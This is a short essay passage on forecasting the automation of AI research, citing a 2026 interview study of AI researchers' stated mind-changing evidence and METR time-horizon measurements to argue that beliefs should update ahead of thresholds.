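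It also helps to say beforehand what would change one's mind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from around August 2025 in which AI researchers said what would change their minds about the automation of their own field. They mentioned coding ability most often. One participant wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another asked when time horizons would reach 40 hours. Time horizons have since reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Someone who named 40 hours as the threshold should already have made most of the change of mind, because each doubling so far made it more likely that AI would reach 40 hours.
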